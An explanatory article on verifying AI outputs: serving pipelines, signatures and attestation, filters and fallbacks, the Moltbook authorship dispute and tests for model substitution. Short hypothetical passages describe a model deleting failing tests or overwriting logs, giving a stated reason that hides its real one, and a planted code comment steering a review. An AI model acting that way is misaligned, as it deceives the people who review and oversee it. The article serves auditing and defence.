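# Can reviewers verify what an AI system actually produced?

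## How a model's output reaches a reviewer

A large language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time by predicting what should come next. Most people who use these models send a request over the internet to a provider, the organisation that runs the model, and read what comes back. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out that these users have no guarantee that the intended model produced the response, and that repeating the computation on their own machines is infeasible for large models.

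Verifying an AI system's output means establishing that the text under review is what the system produced. A reviewer is anyone who must judge an AI system from its output, such as a user deciding whether to act on an answer, a developer looking for a fault, an auditor, or an investigator reconstructing an incident. All of them read text on a screen, and a good deal of software sits between the model and that screen.

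### From request to screen

Suppose a developer asks a hosted model to review a change to a website's login code. The developer types one sentence, the review tool adds the code and some instructions of its own, and the provider usually adds further instructions that the developer never sees. Anyone who contributes to this prompt can steer the review. *VeriLLM* (2025), a proposal for checking models that run on other people's computers, lists rewriting prompts for commercial reasons among the changes that providers make without disclosing them. An outside attacker can also steer the review by planting a comment in the code that reads like an instruction to the model.

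Software then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the provider's systems pick a server for the request. The model on that server computes a score for every token that could come next. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) warn that, to save money, a dishonest provider may run a cheaper, weaker model at this point and return its answer as if it came from the expensive one. *VeriLLM* lists less drastic savings that also change the scores: lower numerical precision, compression of the model's stored intermediate results, and pruning, which removes parts of the model.

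The next step, sampling, uses the scores to pick a token. Suppose the review so far reads "This function is", and the model gives "safe" a score of 2, "unsafe" a score of 1 and "incomplete" a score of 0. (A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens.) Software converts each score z into a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1 the three tokens get about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the share of "safe" rises to 87%. A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. If top-p is 0.9, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their shares add up to at least 90%. At T = 1 this removes "incomplete". The software then draws at random from the rest, picking "safe" about 73% of the time and "unsafe" about 27%. It adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

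Two runs of the same model on the same request can reach opposite verdicts even if nobody has tampered with either, so a reviewer who repeats the request and gets a different answer has learned very little. Grace Kind, in a blog post on verifiable inference, writes the output as O = M_P(I), where M is the model, P is its settings and I is the input. To check O, a reviewer needs to know all three.

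Ordinary bugs can do as much damage here as dishonesty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used the Claude Code programming tool in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.
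- A misconfiguration gave high probabilities to tokens that hardly ever belonged in the text. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.
- A fault in sampling sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. In the example above, that would remove "safe" from the draw.

In the third fault, different parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and so ranked different tokens highest. Anthropic had patched one symptom in December 2024. Its engineers removed the patch in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the top-ranked tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

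Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but nobody could confirm it from the answers alone, because a routing bug and a quiet switch to a cheaper model would look much the same to a reader outside the company.

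Many current models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this reasoning token by token, in the same way as the answer. The provider decides whether the developer sees the raw reasoning, a summary written by another model, or nothing.

Before the text leaves the provider, filters that scan for prohibited content can block it, cut a passage or replace it with a stock refusal. A filter might stop, for example, a review that explains how an attacker could get past a login. The text may then pass through an intermediary, such as a cloud platform, a reseller or a service that picks among several models. An intermediary handles both the request and the reply, so it can edit either one or send the request to a different model. An attacker who breaks into the intermediary can do the same. The route can affect the output even when everyone is honest.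 Anthropic reports that its routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

If the model works as an agent, the developer also depends on the agent harness, the software that carries out and records the actions the model requests. For example, when the model requests a run of the website's tests, the harness runs them, may trim a long result before passing it back, and writes an entry in a log. A model with permission to edit files could itself alter the evidence by deleting a failing test or, if it has access to the log, overwriting it. The provider's staff or the developer's colleagues may also be able to edit the log, and a crash can lose the last entries.

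Finally, a web page, terminal or editor displays the stored text. It interprets formatting marks, collapses long passages and skips characters it cannot draw. A bug in that program or a malicious browser extension can change what the developer reads without changing the stored text.

### Five questions

"Is this what the AI system produced?" combines several questions. Five of them are worth separating because an output can pass any four and fail the fifth, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

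*Origin* concerns which model, in which configuration, produced the output. The origin can be wrong even when nothing else is. If the provider runs a small model in place of the large one the developer paid for, the developer may still receive the small model's complete, unaltered review, displayed correctly, with reasoning that really did lead to the verdict.

*Integrity* means that the output has not changed since the model produced it. Suppose a model writes "This function is not safe" and an intermediary changes one letter, so that the developer reads "This function is now safe". Integrity has failed, even though the text came from the right model, nothing is missing, and the screen shows exactly what arrived.

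*Completeness* means that the reviewer gets everything the system produced. For example, if an agent runs the tests five times and they pass only on the last run, a developer who receives just that run's transcript has an authentic but incomplete record.

*Correct display* means that the screen shows the content that was delivered or signed. Suppose the review reads: "The login check is sound. `<script>` on line 12 lets an attacker run code." On a carelessly built web page, the browser may treat `<script>` as an instruction and hide everything after it, so the developer sees only "The login check is sound." The warning was delivered, and a copy saved to disk would contain it. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating security products, similarly states that evidence that information was delivered does not imply that anyone read or understood it.

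*Faithfulness* means that the reasoning a model states is the reasoning that led to its answer. Suppose the model approves the developer's code change and writes that it traced the password check line by line. It would have rejected the code without the comment "already approved by the security team" in the file. The model's explanation is then wrong about why it approved the change, even though the developer sees the complete output exactly as the model wrote it.

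None of the five settles whether the output is true. The right model can overlook a security hole even when its stated reasons are its actual ones and its review arrives intact, and the small model that the provider secretly substituted may have found the hole. Anchuri and colleagues write that cloud clients cannot be sure responses are "correct", but a proof of inference can guarantee only that the provider carried out the computation as claimed. Someone who understands login code still has to judge whether the login code is safe.

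### Trusted path and trusted channel

Computer login prompts had a version of this problem decades ago. A program that imitated the prompt could collect passwords from people who believed they were typing to the operating system. The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, included a requirement against such imitation. According to the National Computer Security Center, the book first appeared on 15 August 1983, and the department adopted it as a standard in December 1985.

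The requirement was a *trusted path*, a mechanism that lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that together enforce the system's security policy. Untrusted software must be unable to imitate this path. Class B2 systems had to offer a trusted path for login, and only the user could start it. The stricter class B3 required one whenever a sure connection was needed, and the path had to be unmistakably distinguishable from other paths. Windows NT later brought the idea to ordinary offices with Ctrl-Alt-Del, a key combination that interrupts whatever program is running and opens the genuine login prompt.

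In a network, each machine must also be able to verify that it is communicating with the right machine. The Trusted Network Interpretation of 31 July 1987, which adapted the Orange Book to networks, defined a *trusted channel* as a mechanism that lets the security-enforcing parts of two network components communicate directly, that untrusted software cannot imitate, and that preserves the integrity of what passes over it. Evaluators applied the Interpretation to commercial products, as in the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report, Verdix Corporation, Secure Local Area Network* (1990). Common Criteria likewise distinguishes a trusted path, which connects a user to a product's security functions, from a trusted channel, which connects those functions to another trusted product.

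A model's output crosses links of both kinds on its way to a person, so a broader definition of "trusted channel" is more useful here. In this sense, a trusted channel is a link that assures the reviewer of who is at the other end and that nothing was changed on the way. The encrypted connection between a browser and a website is a familiar example. Such a connection protects text only after the text enters it. If a provider has swapped models, the connection carrying the substitute's review will still be secure. If there is an intermediary, the developer's connection ends there and gives no assurance about anything further back.

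The systems also differ in scale. The Orange Book required a B3 system's trusted computing base to be small enough for people to analyse and test. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips and through three platforms, and its own engineers needed weeks to find faults in these systems. An outside reviewer who has to trust all of them is in a much weaker position than the person at the terminal in 1983.

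### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Most technical remedies build on a few tools, one of which is the *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and a change to the data changes it. The Packet Storm website, for instance, lists a 64-character hash beginning 96082dfc beside its copy of the National Computer Security Center's *Glossary of Computer Security Terms* (1988). Anyone who downloads the file can compute its hash and compare the two. A match shows that the file is the one the website described, but not that the website had a genuine copy to begin with. Someone able to replace the file on the site could probably replace the hash as well.

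A *digital signature* deals with that second weakness by tying the hash to a secret key held by the signer. Only someone with that key can make the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes.

A toy version, small enough to check by hand, shows what happens to the altered review. Each letter has a number, from a = 1 to z = 26, and a word's hash is the remainder after dividing the sum of its letters by 33. The word "not" gives 14 + 15 + 20 = 49, so its hash is 16. The provider's secret key is the number 7, and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the provider raises the hash to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. For a hash of 16 this gives 25, so the provider sends "not" with the signature 25.

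The intermediary changes "not" to "now". The developer's software hashes the word it received by adding 14 + 15 + 23 = 52 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 19. It then checks the signature, 25, by cubing it and dividing by 33, which leaves 16. The check fails because 16 and 19 differ. To pass the check, the intermediary would have to attach the signature 13, and computing that signature requires the secret key.

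Real systems work the same way but use much stronger hash functions and keys. In the toy version, "won" and "now" have the same hash, whereas a modern hash function makes it practically impossible to find two texts that do. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the toy version's secret key, but real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long. A failed check still shows only that the text and the signature do not match. The cause could be a forged verdict or a stray space added by a harmless program.

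A valid signature shows that the holder of a key vouched for that exact data. Common Criteria gives digital signatures as an example of "evidence of origin", but origin there means the sender. Showing which model wrote the text requires a separate signed statement. A signed statement that particular software ran, or that an output answered a particular request, is called an *attestation*. In *verifiable ai inference*, vrypan (2026) sketches one for a code security review, a certificate with the names of the agent and the model, hashes of the input and output, a time and a signature. The certificate would prove that a trusted authority says the model ran correctly, but not that it did. vrypan compares this to the signature a software publisher puts on a program and considers it enough for many purposes.

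Hardware can take over part of the authority's role. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a processor isolated from the machine's operator. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves, explains that the hardware measures the software as the enclave starts and signs a report of exactly what it loaded. The reviewer then relies on the chip and its maker for that fact, rather than on the provider's word. The report covers only the launch, so Tinfoil also built a mechanism that publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and lets the client's software check that the server is using them.

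## What counts as what the system produced

A signed statement that a model produced a text is useful only if people agree on what "produced" means. Suppose the model reviewing the login code writes: "The login check is unsafe. An empty password gets past it. Do not merge this change." A filter deletes the second sentence before the text leaves the provider. The developer's agent harness then has a bug and merges the change anyway. "What the system produced" could now mean three different things:

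- The *sampled output* is the text that software drew, token by token, from the neural network's scores. Here it is all three sentences.
- The *returned output* is what the deployed service sent back after any filtering and routing. Here it is two sentences.
- The *executed actions* are what software carried out in the world. Here that is a merge that the model had advised against.

Which reading matters depends on what the reviewer has to decide. A developer about to act on a review can rely only on the returned output, and the provider is responsible for that output whether the network or the filter was at fault. A safety auditor usually wants to know what a model tends to do, such as whether it writes working attack code. That requires the sampled output, because a filter that catches all the attack code would make a dangerous model look harmless. An accident investigator starts from the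 executed actions, such as the deletion of a customer database, and works backwards. The investigator needs all three records because the fault may lie at any step.

### Filters, fallbacks and altered commands

In the example, the model wrote every word that remains after filtering, but its original review also gave a reason for the verdict. Quoting the remaining two sentences as the model's output wrongly implies that it gave no reason. The filtered review is the service's output, and an honest label would show where text was removed.

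The interventions that providers document are usually blunter and leave a trace. When one of Anthropic's classifiers (separate programs that screen requests) blocks a request to the model Claude Fable 5, the developer's software receives a technically successful response with no content. An example in Anthropic's documentation lists "refusal" as the reason for stopping, "cyber" as the category, and zero output tokens. The response still names Fable 5 as the model. A researcher who counted such refusals as evidence of the model's caution would be measuring the classifier's behavior instead. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback*, a set of third-party notes, adds that a refusal can arrive partway through an answer, so developers should treat the text before it as incomplete.

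A fallback hands the request to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a developer can name a second model in the request, such as Claude Opus 4.8, to answer if Fable 5's classifiers decline. Automatic switching is on by default for the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how users can turn it off, so that a flagged message pauses the conversation instead.

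OpenAI does something similar in its programming tool, Codex. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, requests that look like suspicious hacking go to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work, and the user sees a notice. The notice came late for some people. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says it appeared first in an early test version of the command-line program, with other versions to follow within days. Anthropic also began with some safeguards that users couldn't see, on requests about developing advanced language models. It later promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8 every time, in an announcement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

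When the provider announces that it has switched models, the answer is a legitimate returned output, but a different model sampled it. A label naming the first model would be wrong about the answer's origin, just as it would be if the switch were secret.

A harness can also change a command before running it. Suppose an agent requests a run of the website's tests, but a bug in the harness deletes the test folder instead and reports "no failures found". The harness produced the deletion, and the model produced only the request. An investigator who read only the model's text would find nothing wrong, while one who saw only the missing folder would probably blame the model. Investigators need separate records of the command requested and the command run to see where they differ.

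### Is the service the only product?

One could object that the deployed service is the only product, so the network's own output is irrelevant. Nobody outside the provider uses the network on its own, and if the filters stop all the attack code, none of it reaches anyone. This objection is mostly right for a user, and it is right for a regulator who wants to know whether a service is safe today.

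An auditor assessing a model can't treat one service's output as the model's, because the same model can run inside several services. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the safeguards in its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, differ from those in Codex. Anthropic's own apps passed flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, while its API refused them unless the developer had set a fallback. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes customers on Amazon's Bedrock platform retrying the request on another model themselves. A test of one of these services is weak evidence of how the others behave, or of what would happen if the provider loosened a filter.

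Evaluators ran into this problem when they tested Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Claude Code tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Evaluators who wanted Fable 5's results alone had to search the logs and separate out the tasks Opus 4.8 had answered.

Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, and the classifiers flag 100 of them, which go to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Fable 5 solves 810 of its 900 tasks, and Opus 4.8 solves 50 of its 100. The combined score is 86%, which describes what a Claude Code customer gets but not how well Fable 5 performs. Fable 5 scored 90% on the tasks it received, but the flagged tasks are probably different from the rest, so its score on the full test is unknown. To measure it, an auditor would need Anthropic's permission to run the model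 without the classifiers. Good records at least let an auditor separate the two models' results. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records which model gave each answer.

### Were the faulty answers Claude's output?

Filters and fallbacks work as their designers intended. Anthropic's three faults of 2025 (misrouted requests, stray Thai or Chinese characters, and dropped tokens) are harder to classify because the serving software malfunctioned.

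Users had uneven experiences. The routing was "sticky", so if a developer's first message went to the wrong server, later messages probably would too, while a colleague might notice nothing. The stray characters affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week, and never appeared on other companies' platforms. Anthropic gives this variation as one reason the diagnosis was slow, since the complaints didn't point to any single cause. Reports jumped on 29 August, when the company made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, but its engineers did not at first connect the two. The token-dropping fault also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution.

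The faulty answers were plainly Claude's output in the sense that Anthropic's service returned them under Claude's name. A user whose program broke on a corrupted line had no reason to care which component had failed. It is less clear whether the answers count as Claude's output if that means the tokens sampled, because the software was drawing tokens that it should not have drawn.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) judges an output against a specification that fixes the model's weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the *seed*, a number that determines the random draws. An output is correct if it differs from a trusted recomputation only by harmless numerical noise. The service did produce the answers with stray characters or missing tokens, but by this standard they were incorrect outputs of Claude. An auditor who took them as proof that the model had become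 worse at programming would have blamed the weights for a fault in the system that runs the model.

The misrouted answers are a less clear case. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that the servers for long inputs ran a differently trained version of the model. If so, a different network produced those answers. Anthropic mentions only a different server configuration, and outsiders cannot check whether the model also differed. Even specialists can mix up the faults. *DiFR* attributes the Thai characters to the dropped tokens, whereas Anthropic traces them to a separate misconfiguration.

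In spring 2026 users complained again, and this time the cause lay elsewhere. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, and blames three changes to the products built around them:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April a bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
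- On 16 April a new instruction told the model to keep most final answers to 100 words. A later test found a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

If Anthropic's account is right, the network and the sampling software correctly processed the inputs and settings they received. Claude Code's users were right to complain, even though an auditor testing the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

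### When a person writes the text

Suppose an employee of the provider types "This function is safe" instead of running the model, which would have written the same words. The developer may lose nothing, but the text still isn't sampled output, because no sampling took place.

In the earlier example, the model wrote "safe" only about 73% of the time. If an employee typed "safe" in every review, each review would be one the model could easily have written, but an auditor who collected 100 of them would wrongly conclude that the model never doubts the code. Apart from numerical noise, what the model would have written is determined only once the random seed is fixed.

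Some technical checks do not distinguish text that a model generated from text it only processed. In one family of methods, the provider sends a fingerprint of the network's internal calculations along with the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run it through the model and obtain a valid fingerprint.

A public dispute of this kind began in early 2026 over Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only that opened in late January. People could supposedly read but not post. Agents seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion and write manifestos against humanity, and the posts made international news.

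*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, showed that Moltbook had no way to tell an AI from a person with a script. About 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents. Anyone could publish a post as an "agent" with a simple web request. Until the site fixed its database on 31 January and 1 February, anyone could also take over an agent's account or rewrite existing posts.

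Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said that he had written one of the viral posts himself. News reports disagree about which post he meant, which weakens his confession as evidence. *AI or human?* (Desmarais, 2026) identifies the post as a manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". Complex links his claim to a post about a platform that humans could not read, and treats the claim as unverified.

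In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.44. Li counted accounts with ratios below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

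These figures deserve caution. An earlier version of the analysis, which Desmarais reported, put 27% of accounts in the regular group and 37% in the human-like one. Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on and relied mainly on a shutdown of the site that reset every agent's login. Li's explanations of what happened after the restart contradict each other. Irregular accounts dominated the first six hours, which Li attributes to regular agents having to wait for their owners to log them in again. Elsewhere, Li attributes a surge of regular accounts over the following days to their not needing that help.

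Timing also can't show who chose the words. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that calls even the bot-written posts "more puppetry than autonomy", which is a different complaint from Girnus's story. If a person tells an agent to write a manifesto, the model samples the text even though the idea is human, but it samples nothing if the person types the manifesto and posts it from the agent's account. Both cases could produce the same irregular timing.

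Writing style is similarly limited as evidence. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) describes a program that matched Moltbook posts to the right account 89.6% of the time, against 45.8% on Reddit, a discussion site for people. A post that didn't fit its account's usual style would be suspicious, but a new instruction to the agent could also explain the mismatch.

Estimates of the share of Moltbook posts written by people differ widely. *Humans can post on Moltbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that people wrote two thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts. The founder of GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, thinks the site is mostly AI-generated. Both could be right if the few human posts attracted most of the attention, as he suspects.

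Moltbook has since tried to keep people out. Wikipedia's *Moltbook* reports that the site introduced a "reverse CAPTCHA", a test meant to filter out humans, in February 2026. Meta bought the site in March, and TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes a Meta executive saying that the Moltbook team had given agents a way to verify their identity. Neither measure shows whether a person or an agent wrote a post, since a person could let an agent pass the test and then supply the text.

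An attestation that the provider signed at the moment of generation would be much better evidence, but a reviewer would need to see the request as well as the text. If someone told a model to repeat a manifesto word for word, the provider could truthfully sign the result as sampled output, and only the prompt would show that a person wrote it. A missing attestation would not prove that a person wrote the post, because the agent may have used a model on its owner's computer, with no provider to sign the output.

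## Checking which model produced an output

A reviewer who receives no attestation can still test whether a service runs the model it advertises. Researchers call it *model substitution* when a provider runs a different model without telling the customer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a *quantized* copy that stores the weights at lower precision, a retrained variant, or an unrelated model. A provider usually does this to save money, but may also reroute requests because the advertised model is overloaded.

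### Evidence from unofficial resellers

Official access to the leading models is expensive, and OpenAI does not offer it at all in some countries, including China and Russia. Resellers serve people who cannot afford or obtain official access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *shadow API* for a service that independently sells access to a well-known model and does not disclose where it sends the requests. The term excludes documented routes such as Microsoft's Azure.

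The researchers started with 2,113 papers from two AI conferences in 2024 that came with public code. Of these, 92 used language models through an API, including 21 that used a shadow API. The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs, then repeated the search with each new address they found until no more turned up. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which appeared in peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

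They then audited three popular services between September and December 2025. Each sold the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is the address where software sends requests for one model). They compared each endpoint's test scores with those of the official API. They also used LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with a database of known models, and returns the closest match and its distance.

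The widest gap in scores, 47.21 percentage points, was on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services. On the identity check, 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but at a much greater distance than the official API did.

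Substitute models probably didn't cause the worst of the low scores. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning shortened or switched off. If so, the origin would still be wrong, because origin includes the configuration, but a test that checks only for a different model would miss it.

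A failed identity check doesn't always point to a cheaper model. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer 2.5 Flash. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet on competition mathematics they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. A model that small should have done far worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can do about as well as the official model on standard tests. LLMmap may instead have named the wrong model, since it can return only models in its database and neither match was close. Those two endpoints were probably serving something unusual, but it is uncertain what.

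The method's own errors can't explain most of the failures. The researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three with known substitutes, and LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm rather than 11.

The most convincing case is an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini, at 9% above the official price, that matched the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score almost the same on graduate-level science questions (44.61% for GPT-4o-mini and 42.93% for Qwen), so a customer who tried only those would not have noticed a difference. The gap is much larger on competition mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini scores 14.44% and Qwen 3.33%.

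These results cover three resellers and provide little evidence about official providers or large cloud platforms, but they still matter to safety reviewers. In one test of a method for tricking models into answering harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated how easily the official model can be tricked.

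### Tests that use only the answers

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually give a family name, such as Gemma, but can't reliably state their size or whether they have been quantized. A provider can also add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", and doing so made the answers much less accurate. Classifiers trained on writing style do better with unrelated models. Earlier work reported about 98% accuracy for telling different models apart and about 80% for distinguishing larger and smaller models in one family. When Cai and colleagues tried to separate four models from their quantized copies, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than chance.

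A *two-sample test* checks whether two collections of answers could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed one called Model Equality Testing for this purpose. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how often the answers agree.

Suppose the prompt asks for a one-word verdict on the login code. The trusted copy answers "safe" 73% of the time and "unsafe" 27%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61. Two answers from the service agree with probability 0.5, and an answer from the trusted copy agrees with one from the service with probability 0.5. The test adds the first two probabilities and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.61 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.11. If the two sources were identical, the result would be zero.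 For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which both texts have the same token.

With a limited number of answers, some discrepancy will appear by chance. The auditor therefore mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a discrepancy as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

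Cai and colleagues tried this test on models quantized to 8 bits. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the test detected the quantized copy less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would falsely flag an honest provider. It worked better on two models with 70 billion parameters, but only when the quantized copy answered most of the requests. When the quantized copy answered a fifth of the requests and the original answered the rest, the detection rate fell to about 5%.

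Occasional substitution is hard to detect because the test squares the differences. In the example above, suppose the service uses the substitute for one request in five. It then outputs "safe" about 68% of the time instead of 73%, and the discrepancy drops from about 0.11 to 0.004. Cutting the rate of substitution to a fifth makes the signal 25 times weaker. At that rate, a very different substitute would still be easier to catch than the near-identical copies in this experiment.

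Model Equality Testing can miss larger changes too. In the controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, it accepted 18.67% of the substitute models, compared with 5% for LLMmap. In their audit, one reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official API on competition mathematics, but the test found no significant difference between the two sets of answers. The opposite error also occurs. Cai and colleagues report large discrepancies between two installations of the same model, even when one belonged to a reputable provider.

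Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed a *rank-based uniformity test*, which Karvonen and colleagues describe. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, its answers should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If they cluster near the bottom, the trusted copy assigns them low probability, and another model probably produced them. The test needs many reference answers, and Zhu and colleagues report that it can't reliably distinguish a model from its 8-bit copy.

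Some services also return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. These carry much more information than the words. If a trusted copy gives "safe" a probability of 73%, its log-probability is about −0.31. If the service reports −0.69, which corresponds to 50%, one answer reveals a difference that would take dozens of answers to detect from the text alone. Cai and colleagues conclude that log-probability checks, where possible, give stronger guarantees than checks on text alone. In March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Several providers had restricted related features after researchers showed that outsiders could use them to reconstruct a model's full set of scores.

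A dishonest provider can defeat any of these tests if it recognizes them. It could send well-known test questions to the genuine model and use the substitute for everything else. It could supply genuine log-probabilities in the same way. An auditor who sends prompts taken from ordinary work at unpredictable times is harder to fool.

### Why repeated runs differ

An auditor who has a copy of the model can also check a particular output. The obvious method, running the model again on the same input and comparing the two texts, often fails even when the provider is honest. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, so that the software always took the highest-scoring token. The runs produced 80 different outputs.

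The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the server is processing together, which changes with traffic. Some models also divide their work among specialized parts called experts, and the other requests on the server can affect which experts handle a token.

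Most of these differences are harmless, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can determine which one is selected. The selected token then becomes part of the input for the next one, so the two texts diverge. An auditor who compares only the finished texts may see a large mismatch that began with a single rounding error.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that specially written software can remove most of this variation on fixed hardware. An auditor with the same hardware and software could then demand an exact match. But providers often use several kinds of chip, so outside auditors usually have to allow for some numerical noise.

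### Token-DiFR, step by step

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to separate numerical noise from real changes. It checks each token against the text that the provider says came before it, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. It also removes the random element by having both sides use the same seed. The steps are as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the full specification, from the model's weights to the seed.
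2. The provider generates the output. For each possible token, its software adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to the model's score. The token with the highest total wins.
3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished output into a trusted copy of the model, which computes scores for every position in one pass. Reading a text this way is often three to five times faster than generating it.
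4. The auditor uses the seed to recreate the random numbers, adds them to the trusted copy's scores, and finds the token that should have won.
5. The auditor subtracts the total of the token that the provider returned from the total of the winner. If they are the same token, the difference is zero.
6. The auditor averages the differences over many tokens and flags the output if the average exceeds a threshold.

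The random numbers in the second step are called Gumbel noise. Their distribution ensures that picking the token with the highest total gives each token exactly the same chance of being chosen as ordinary sampling would. Many serving programs already sample this way because it is fast.

The following example uses a temperature of 1.

| Token | Model's score | Noise | Total | Difference if the provider returns it |
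|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| unsafe | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| incomplete | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 2.6 |

The model gives "safe" the highest probability, but with this seed the correct output is "unsafe". If the provider returns "safe", the difference is 0.2, which rounding might explain. If it returns "incomplete", the difference is 2.6, which is much harder to explain by rounding. If the agreed settings included a top-p of 0.9, the software would have removed "incomplete" before sampling, because the other two words already have about 92% of the probability. The auditor would then treat the difference as infinite. In practice, the method caps such values so that a single outlier doesn't dominate the average.

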